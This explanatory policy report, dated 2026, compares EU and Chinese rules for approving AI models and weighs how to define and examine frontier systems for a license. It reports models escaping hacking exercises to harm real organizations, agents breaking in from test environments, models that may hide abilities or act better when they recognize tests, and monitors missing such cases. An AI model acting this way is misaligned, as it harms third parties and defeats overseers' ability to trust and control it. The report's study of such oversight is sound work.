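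The EU almost left those models out. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with voluntary codes. The negotiators settled on binding duties that fall mainly on the most capable models. Enforcement began less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, faster than the six-year median delay between trigger and control for the older technologies.

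### What the EU requires of the largest developers

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51 of the act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

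Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the act's explanatory text, explains that early notice is possible because developers plan training and set aside computing power well in advance. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite crossing the threshold, but the duties apply if the Commission disagrees. The procedure does not require the developer to stop training while it waits for an answer.

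The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most leading developers meet these duties by following a code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. Companies that have not signed the code can expect more questions from the regulator.

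In July 2026 the European Commission said that advanced models must be evaluated before they go on the EU market. The developer does the evaluation and, unlike with drug approval, no official has to accept the result before the release.

### What the Commission can forbid

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and tell a developer to reduce a risk. Under Article 93 it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

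The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, sets out the detailed procedures. Examiners may receive a model's trained parameters, its source code and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of their activity. The EU already had the legal power to demand "employee-like access" when Amodei offered it to outside evaluators in September.

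The same regulation gives the Commission the power closest in EU law to refusing a license. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the act. A licensing authority has an easier task, because it can refuse an applicant who has failed to prove that a product is safe. The AI Act also has no waiting period like the sixty days in the American drug law of 1938.

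None of this amounts to a license to train. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from a privacy professionals' association, says the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The act also mostly excludes purely internal use, unless it is essential to a product for customers or affects people's rights. The Commission may learn of a large training run while it is going on, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's consent.

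### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, officials said they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, Reuters reported (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

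The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties.

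On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, went further and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to talk publicly about a recall in connection with actual incidents.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, which began in test environments. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It also reports lawyers' view that the act does not cover testing because of its research exemption.

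The plain wording of the exemption supports the lawyers' reading. But the act also requires developers to manage the risk of losing control of a model, and a duty that began only at release would come too late if the model escaped before then. The European Commission has published guidelines on these rules, but as its *General FAQ* acknowledges, they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. If the court agrees with the lawyers, the act will have little force before a model is released, which is when the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened.

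By early December the Commission had announced no fine or forced withdrawal. Its record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that such penalties could take a while. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe, reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission's planned center for evaluating models will not open until 2027.

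The European Commission has an explicit power to stop a model but has so far used its new powers mainly to ask questions. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, stopped Fable 5 within three days of its release, on a doubtful legal theory.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Legislators can also postpone a law's requirements after passing it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These are systems whose use can seriously affect people, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and they need not be advanced. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Duties for stand-alone systems now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for AI built into regulated products begin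 on 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The European Commission justified the proposal by citing implementation problems that companies and other interested parties had raised during 2025. Some of these problems were real. Technical standards were late, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was the previous August. But governments that miss deadlines and then vote to extend them are also a fair example of what skeptics mean when they say a regime would not last.

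The omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Christoph was already reporting this in May, so the July hack cannot explain it. A more likely reason is that the high-risk rules burden thousands of banks, employers and manufacturers and depend on 27 national governments, while the frontier rules burden a handful of developers, most of them American, and have a single enforcer. A license for frontier models would share those advantages. The omnibus also gave the AI Office more work and banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, so legislators were willing to tighten some rules while postponing others.

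### How China approves public AI services

China's rules come closer to requiring a license at launch. Under measures that seven government bodies issued in July 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot.

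The company tests its own model or hires someone to do it. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with information about its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and try out the model. They pass acceptable applications to the national office, which makes the final decision and issues a filing number. If a company builds an app on a model that has already been through this process, it usually only has to register the app locally.

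Chinese law distinguishes a filing, which in principle only gives notice, from a license. For chatbots the distinction matters little in practice, because a company has to wait for a filing number before opening the service to the public. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the first approvals. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and more since. It publishes approvals but not refusals, so outsiders can't calculate how often it turns companies down.

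The assessment mainly concerns what a chatbot says. A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the state, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. The company must check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96 percent must pass.

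These pass marks show that a government can turn vague political demands into numbers an applicant can meet, which is part of what Yudkowsky asked for in 2003. They don't measure catastrophic risk. The 2024 standard told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but set no test for any of this. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and weapons at greater length but is only advisory. A model as good at hacking as Mythos could therefore pass by avoiding forbidden political topics.

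Later changes have not closed this gap. A new article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, promises support for AI research, better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but the law did not create a permit for training. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which also regulate a service and its effects on users.

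The 2023 measures expressly exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot AI, for example, must file before it opens a new chatbot to Chinese users, but these rules do not require it to get permission before training the underlying model.

| Stage | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer notifies the Commission, but needs no permission | No filing |
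| Purely internal use | Mostly outside the act | Outside the 2023 measures |
| Public launch | Developer evaluates its own model, and the Commission can intervene in urgent cases | Developer needs the CAC to accept its filing |
| After launch | Commission can test the model, fine the developer or seek a recall | Authorities can order corrections or suspend the service |

The EU examines catastrophic risks but doesn't require approval. China does require approval, but its review leaves out most of those risks. To move toward a frontier license, the EU would have to add a waiting period and an approval decision, which means new legislation, while the CAC could add tests for hacking or biological weapons to a process companies already go through. Extending either system to cover training would be a larger change, because both laws deliberately exempt research.

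### Would a Chinese regulator be able to refuse?

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a twenty-year moratorium on superintelligence, with licenses for models above a certain size. It relies on national regulators that have "adequate independence from political decision-making" and can stop a training run, revoke a license or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. Critics object that China has no such regulators and is unlikely to create them, because its agencies answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from ministries, local officials and favored companies. A regulator might at first overlook an under-reported training run, and later help a national champion hide its progress.

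One precedent is the separate commission China set up in the early 2000s to regulate electricity independently. The state planning agency kept control of prices, and the government merged the commission into the energy administration in 2013. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. They had already approved the sale, but shortly before they halted it, the company's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulators.

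Local officials are another difficulty because their careers have long depended on growth and investment. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. An AI laboratory that brings a province money and prestige could get similar protection. Oversight inside companies can also be weak. The shopping company Pinduoduo distributed an app that exploited flaws in Android to collect data and interfere with rivals, and nobody at the company stopped it.

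The best reply is that a licensing regime needs competent examiners whose work others can check, and that independence is only one way to get them. China's civil nuclear regulator sits inside a ministry, yet it has a good safety record and works alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The pollution case also ended better than it began, because Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. Some food safety research links greater Party involvement to more openness by regulators. Many Chinese technology companies already have Party committees, which could in principle watch for violations.

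Political independence is also rare elsewhere. If political control ruled out licensing, it would also count against the American arrangement, which a cabinet secretary runs. American companies can at least sue, though.

The Ant case is poor evidence of independent regulation, but it shows that the Chinese state can stop one of its most valuable companies within days. Beijing could use that power against a laboratory that defied its rules, but no Chinese agency could refuse a model that Beijing itself wanted. The nuclear precedent has the same limit. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which of its civilian sites to offer for international inspection, and its weapons program is not inspected.

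## Deciding which systems need a license

A Chinese company can easily tell whether it must file with the internet regulator, because it knows whether it is about to open a chatbot to the public. It is harder to define who needs a license to train a model, because the model does not exist yet. Developers commit chips and staff months ahead, so they need to know before they start whether they must wait for permission. A court that punishes a company for training without a license also has to be satisfied that the company could have known it needed one.

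Ideally the law would apply to dangerous abilities directly. But Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may already have stolen it. Legislators have therefore looked for substitutes. They can decide which systems a law covers by training compute, measured capability, the developer's size or spending, or a definition that a regulator can adjust. Most laws combine at least two of these.

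### Counting operations

Training compute is the most common choice because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For an ordinary language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data and by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8×10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 used in California's SB 53 and President Biden's revoked order. None of these thresholds triggers a license requirement, but a licensing law could use the same numbers.

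Proposals for international agreements vary more. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found one with thresholds starting at 10^21 operations. Belfield puts GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to keep a story consistent, at 2×10^21, so this proposal would cover a system that now looks harmless. Of the plans compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), two require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 operations and prohibit training above 10^27. The strictest plan regulates training from 10^22 and prohibits it from 10^24.

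A compute threshold can also cover harmless models because they are old or inefficient. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 operations to train, and anyone who repeated its training today would have to notify the European Commission. A developer using current methods could match GPT-4 with far less compute and would not have to notify anyone.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

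*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It uses results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and relates C to training compute, F, with the equation C = k ln F + b. Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k across three families of Llama models was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. At constant capability, ln F therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means the compute needed becomes about six times smaller.

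The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The chip and cost figures assume that each H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second, that the training run achieves 40 percent of this, and that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s for a 100-day run | Rental cost | California's 10^26 | EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
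| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $140 million | At the threshold | Above |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 4,800 | $23 million | Below | Above |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 800 | $3.9 million | Below | Below |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 130 | $640,000 | Below | Below |

At this rate, a threshold becomes ten times too high in about fifteen months. The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, depending on which Llama family they used, and they found about a ninefold improvement when they looked only at the models with the best algorithms. The last row is probably too low. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so gains at 10^26 may not carry over fully to 10^23.

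There is already evidence of this problem. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that this count includes training after the initial run. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, which is possible because Kaplan's figure covers only most of the models.

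Anthropic's models trained with less than 10^26 operations fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, and Biden's order would not have covered them either. The EU's threshold is lower and covers any model trained with more than 10^25. Anthropic has not published exact figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether some of its models fall below that threshold too. Anthropic must publish a safety framework in California if it has trained even one model above 10^26, but the state's duties for each new frontier model do not apply to its models below that level.

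Anthropic draws the same conclusion about the law. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If the sixfold estimate is right, the lower threshold would stay useful for about fifteen months longer.

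Legislators also have to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected it to rise so that it would cover only a few of the newest systems. The regulator would then deal with the same handful of companies, but models with last year's abilities would not need a license, even as more developers built them. To keep covering models as dangerous as today's, legislators would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and more and more developers would need a license.

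### Compute used after the initial training

After initial training on text, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples. SB 53 counts the compute used for both toward the model's total. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so it can change what a model does while adding little to the total.

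Who did the original training matters more than who modified the model later. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Almost no fine-tuning comes close to that. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also raises the question of whether to count the original compute. If a model trained with 10^26 operations is used to train another with 10^24, a regulator that counts only the second run will miss much of the computation behind the smaller model. But counting the first run in full could require a license for every small model distilled from a large one.

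Compute used while a model runs is even harder to count. A model can use more of it by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the effect with a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 when it can make repeated attempts. The EU threshold does not count compute used while a model runs, and neither did Biden's.

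*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs, in any measure of performance. This would be difficult for a license, because nobody knows when a developer applies how heavily customers will use the model. The total would also be a poor guide to risk, since a popular homework helper may use more compute than a hacking tool with ten users. A regulator could limit the compute spent on a single task, but it would then have to monitor customers' use, which would clearly reduce their privacy. Ansari concludes that training compute thresholds are useful as a first screen but inadequate on their own.

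### Measuring capability

Better algorithms do not weaken a threshold based on what a model can do. Executive Order 14409 uses this kind of threshold in its hacking test, as do the EU in its definition of systemic risk and the Sanders–Casar bill in its list of forbidden characteristics.

Such a line suits a license to release a model, because by then the model exists and can be tested. For a license to train, the developer would have to predict the result. One possible basis is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Loss falls fairly regularly as compute grows, so developers can forecast it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea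 but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their coding and scientific problem-solving. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

Tests miss dangers they don't cover, as the executive order's hacking test misses biological weapons. They can also flag harmless systems as dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about viruses is much easier than helping an amateur make one. This suggests using a simple test to clear models and a more realistic one before refusing them a license.

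### Licensing the developer

A company knows its own revenue and can work out what it spends on AI. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, also varies its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A law that licensed companies based on their revenue or AI spending could cover all of Anthropic's models, however few operations each took to train, including models the company never released.

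Revenue is a poor measure for companies that don't sell anything yet. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Development spending, which the revised FRONTIER Act takes into account, would cover such a company. But efficiency gains make a spending threshold less effective in the same way as a compute threshold, as the cost column in the table shows. A small laboratory that copies last year's methods could stay below both.

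The opposite error is to cover a supermarket chain because it has high revenue and uses AI to forecast milk sales. California avoids this by applying its revenue test only to companies that have also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The combination is sensible, but it brings back the weakness of the compute threshold, because it exempts a rich company whose models all fall below 10^26. California is still working out which companies to include. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts this among the early implementation choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

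### Letting a regulator move the line

If a threshold goes out of date this quickly, a legislature that writes it into statute will have to keep amending it. The EU lets the Commission update its threshold and designate individual models below it. SB 1047 would have given a California agency a similar power. Under SB 53, the state's technology department must report each year from 2027 on whether the definitions need to change (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but only the legislature can change them.

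The faster AI progresses, the more often the regulator should revise its thresholds. If progress is sixfold a year, a threshold that was right in January is about 35 percent too high after two months and six times too high by the next January. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion by Heim and Koessler that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. One draft treaty would have its members meet at least once a year, but a committee of countries that needs everyone's agreement would probably struggle to revise thresholds even that often.

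The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set limits on AI development, a power flexible enough to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. But such discretion leaves room for favoritism, and a decision can surprise a developer, as the June export letter did.

The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a schedule for lowering the threshold. The threshold might fall by a third every quarter unless the regulator decided otherwise, and training runs already under way could finish under the old threshold. Developers would then know the rule well in advance, and an official who wanted to exempt or target one company would have to depart from the schedule publicly.

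### Research inside the company

A license required only for release would not cover a model that its developer uses internally without releasing it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 included a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The model most useful for building more powerful AI was therefore one that a release license would not have covered. SAFE AI would close this gap by testing models before internal use, but MONITOR would not close it.

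The EU's AI Act is commonly read as mostly excluding purely internal use, but Ansari cites an analysis by Matteo Pistillo that finds only narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties would require in practice while a model is running inside a company.

Thresholds for single models also work poorly for research. A laboratory could run a thousand experiments of 10^23 operations each, using 10^26 in total, without crossing the California or the EU threshold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all the computing time it uses and label each job by purpose. A regulator could then license the total computing a company uses for research that makes models more capable. The paper argues that, with extra auditing measures, the error could stay around 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. Someone would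 still have to decide which work counts, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful.

Requiring a license once AI performs a certain share of the research would be more direct. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking that share, but nobody has turned it into a measure that a court could use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that would be. Even with unusually good access, the evaluators found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what they considered most informative before publication. A regulator could demand everything, but it would still have to interpret it. For now, total research compute is the more practical basis for a license.

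### Models that nobody can recall

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a regulator that set the threshold too high can correct the mistake by ordering the developer to switch the model off. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, so it has to decide whether the model needs a license before the developer publishes the weights, taking into account how other people might modify the model.

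The original safeguards matter little in that decision, because users can remove them by fine-tuning. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, 1 percent of the original compute is 3.8×10^23 operations, which would cost roughly $530,000 at the prices in the table. That is below the California and EU thresholds, so whoever did the fine-tuning would probably not need a license under either one. A published model can also become more dangerous without further training, when people write better software for it to use or let it work on problems for longer.

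A licensing law could set a lower threshold for publishing a model's parameters than for selling access to it, and require examiners to test a version without safeguards. Most open-weight models are harmless, and universities and small companies depend on them, so a very low threshold would do real damage. For these models, a capability test is better than a compute count, because the developer has a finished model to test and loses little by waiting a few weeks. But the test has to leave a margin for later improvements to the model, and nobody knows how large it should be. American and European regulators also have little control over a developer who publishes from elsewhere. Ansari cites research concluding that restricting open-weight models without also controlling hardware only moves the risk.

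### Is there a workable line?

People who say that no workable line exists expect a line to be clear enough for a court to apply and to keep its meaning as the technology changes. Compute and revenue thresholds are clear enough, and California and the EU already use them. A fixed compute threshold does lose its meaning over time, and Anthropic's figures suggest that California's lost much of its meaning within about a year of the law's passage. But a licensing threshold only determines whom the regulator examines. If the threshold is somewhat too low, the regulator receives some unnecessary applications, which it can approve quickly.

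The methods also fail in different ways, so a law that combines them will do better than any one alone. It could require a license for any company that spends heavily on AI development, including internal research, and for anyone else whose training run exceeds a compute threshold that falls over time. A model would then have to pass capability tests before it could be used, and a stricter test before its parameters could be published. Each part has a precedent in an existing law or bill, although no legislature has yet combined them in a licensing law.

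Training thresholds work only while dangerous models are expensive to train. *The Closing Window* (2026) says they are effective only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that someone can monitor and models below the threshold are not dangerous. If the sixfold estimate holds, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will cost about $4 million in December 2028, when most of SAFE AI's duties might begin. The regulator could still license the leading laboratories then, but thousands of other organizations could afford to build the models those laboratories have now.

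## Examining a system before it is approved

A licensing regulator has to decide which applicants to approve, and skeptics doubt that any regulator could do this competently and in time. No country yet examines frontier models under a full licensing law, but in 2026 government offices, outside evaluators and developers' own safety teams all did parts of such an examination. Their experience gives a fair idea of how a regulator would examine an application.

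### An application from start to finish

The examiners could be government staff, as they are at the FDA. They could work for private independent verification organizations, as in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills. Or they could be embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access its employees have. In all three designs, the developer writes the safety argument, a government agency decides whether to approve the system, and a court hears appeals. The table shows how the designs would otherwise differ.

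| Step | Government testers | Independent verification organizations | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | Developer tells the agency | Developer tells the agency and a verifier | Evaluators see the plans as they develop, and the developer tells the agency |
| Access to the model | Agency borrows it, without safeguards if necessary | Verifier gets what the law or its contract allows | Evaluators use company laptops and internal tools |
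| Testing | Agency staff, who may use classified information | Verifier's staff | Evaluators, who also see the company's own tests |
| Checking the safety argument | Agency staff | Verifier's staff | Evaluators, who can compare it with internal records |
| Monitoring after approval | Incident reports and repeat tests | Periodic audits | Continuous observation |
| Main weakness | Too few experts | Developer may choose and pay the verifier | Company may control access and publication |

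The developer would give notice before training so that examiners could set aside staff and computers. The examiners would then need access, and more than a copy of the finished model if they also wanted to know how the company trained it and how it behaved when employees used it. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies. In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

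Testers check a model for dangerous abilities by giving it a difficult task and recording how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing office, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Examiners evidently need safety rules for their own tests, and AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

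Those runs were meant to measure ability, but they also revealed misaligned behavior, meaning behavior the developer did not intend. Examiners can test for this directly by checking whether a model stays within its instructions and honestly reports what it did. This is harder than testing hacking skill, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

No set of tests covers everything, so the developer also has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to exist undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment the company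 knows about. These claims depend on one another, because a model that could hide its abilities might also get past the safeguards. The company lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. An examiner has to find the weakest claim and decide whether the conclusion holds without it.

The agency can then approve the model, refuse it or approve it with conditions, such as a limited set of customers or an extra filter on requests. If the agency refuses, the developer needs an appeal that takes weeks at most, because a model can become outdated during an ordinary lawsuit. Under a licensing system the model stays off the market while the court decides, whereas if the government has to sue to stop a release, the model usually stays on sale until a judge intervenes.

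Monitoring has to continue after approval, because developers update their models and customers find new uses for them. This can mean searching hundreds of millions of records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which a model had broken into somebody's real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search that followed, in which a first scan of 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for review by Claude, the company's own AI. Claude found no further case as serious.

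The fourth case came to light because Anthropic had to prepare records for an outsider, which is a good argument for outside examination. But no regulator could hire enough people to read nine million transcripts, so monitoring will depend on AI. An examiner who uses the applicant's model for this may overlook problems that the model fails to detect.

### What METR could and could not establish

The best available evidence about this kind of examination comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the section's eight-claim argument in October. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, before METR's staff had employee-like access, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part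 of the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

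This last doubt matters most for licensing. If a dangerous model would probably have passed the same examination, passing it is weak evidence of safety. The favorable verdict also relied on the argument that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. That argument stops working when the developer trains a stronger model, which the next application will cover.

Two other METR reviews had a similar outcome. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It agreed because the model had already been on the market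 for some time, and neither METR's tests nor public reports suggested that it could automate a major field of research.

An examiner working before release wouldn't have evidence from public use. In its review of one model's potential for sabotage, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use. A regulator could recover some of this information by first licensing a model for a few hundred customers and deciding on a general release later. That would help with dangers that appear in everyday use, but would do little about a model that causes harm only when a rare opportunity arises.

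METR had far more access in November, when it again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Better access had led to a more specific disagreement but had not settled the matter.

Measurements of ability are also becoming less precise for the most capable models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR's estimate was 16 hours or more, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8.5 hours all the way to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a licensing rule had required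 stricter treatment for models above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether that version was covered.

Examiners today can show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, find flaws in a developer's argument, and sometimes conclude that a model is too weak to do great harm. They cannot show that a highly capable model has no hidden tendency to do such harm.

### When OpenAI refused its own model

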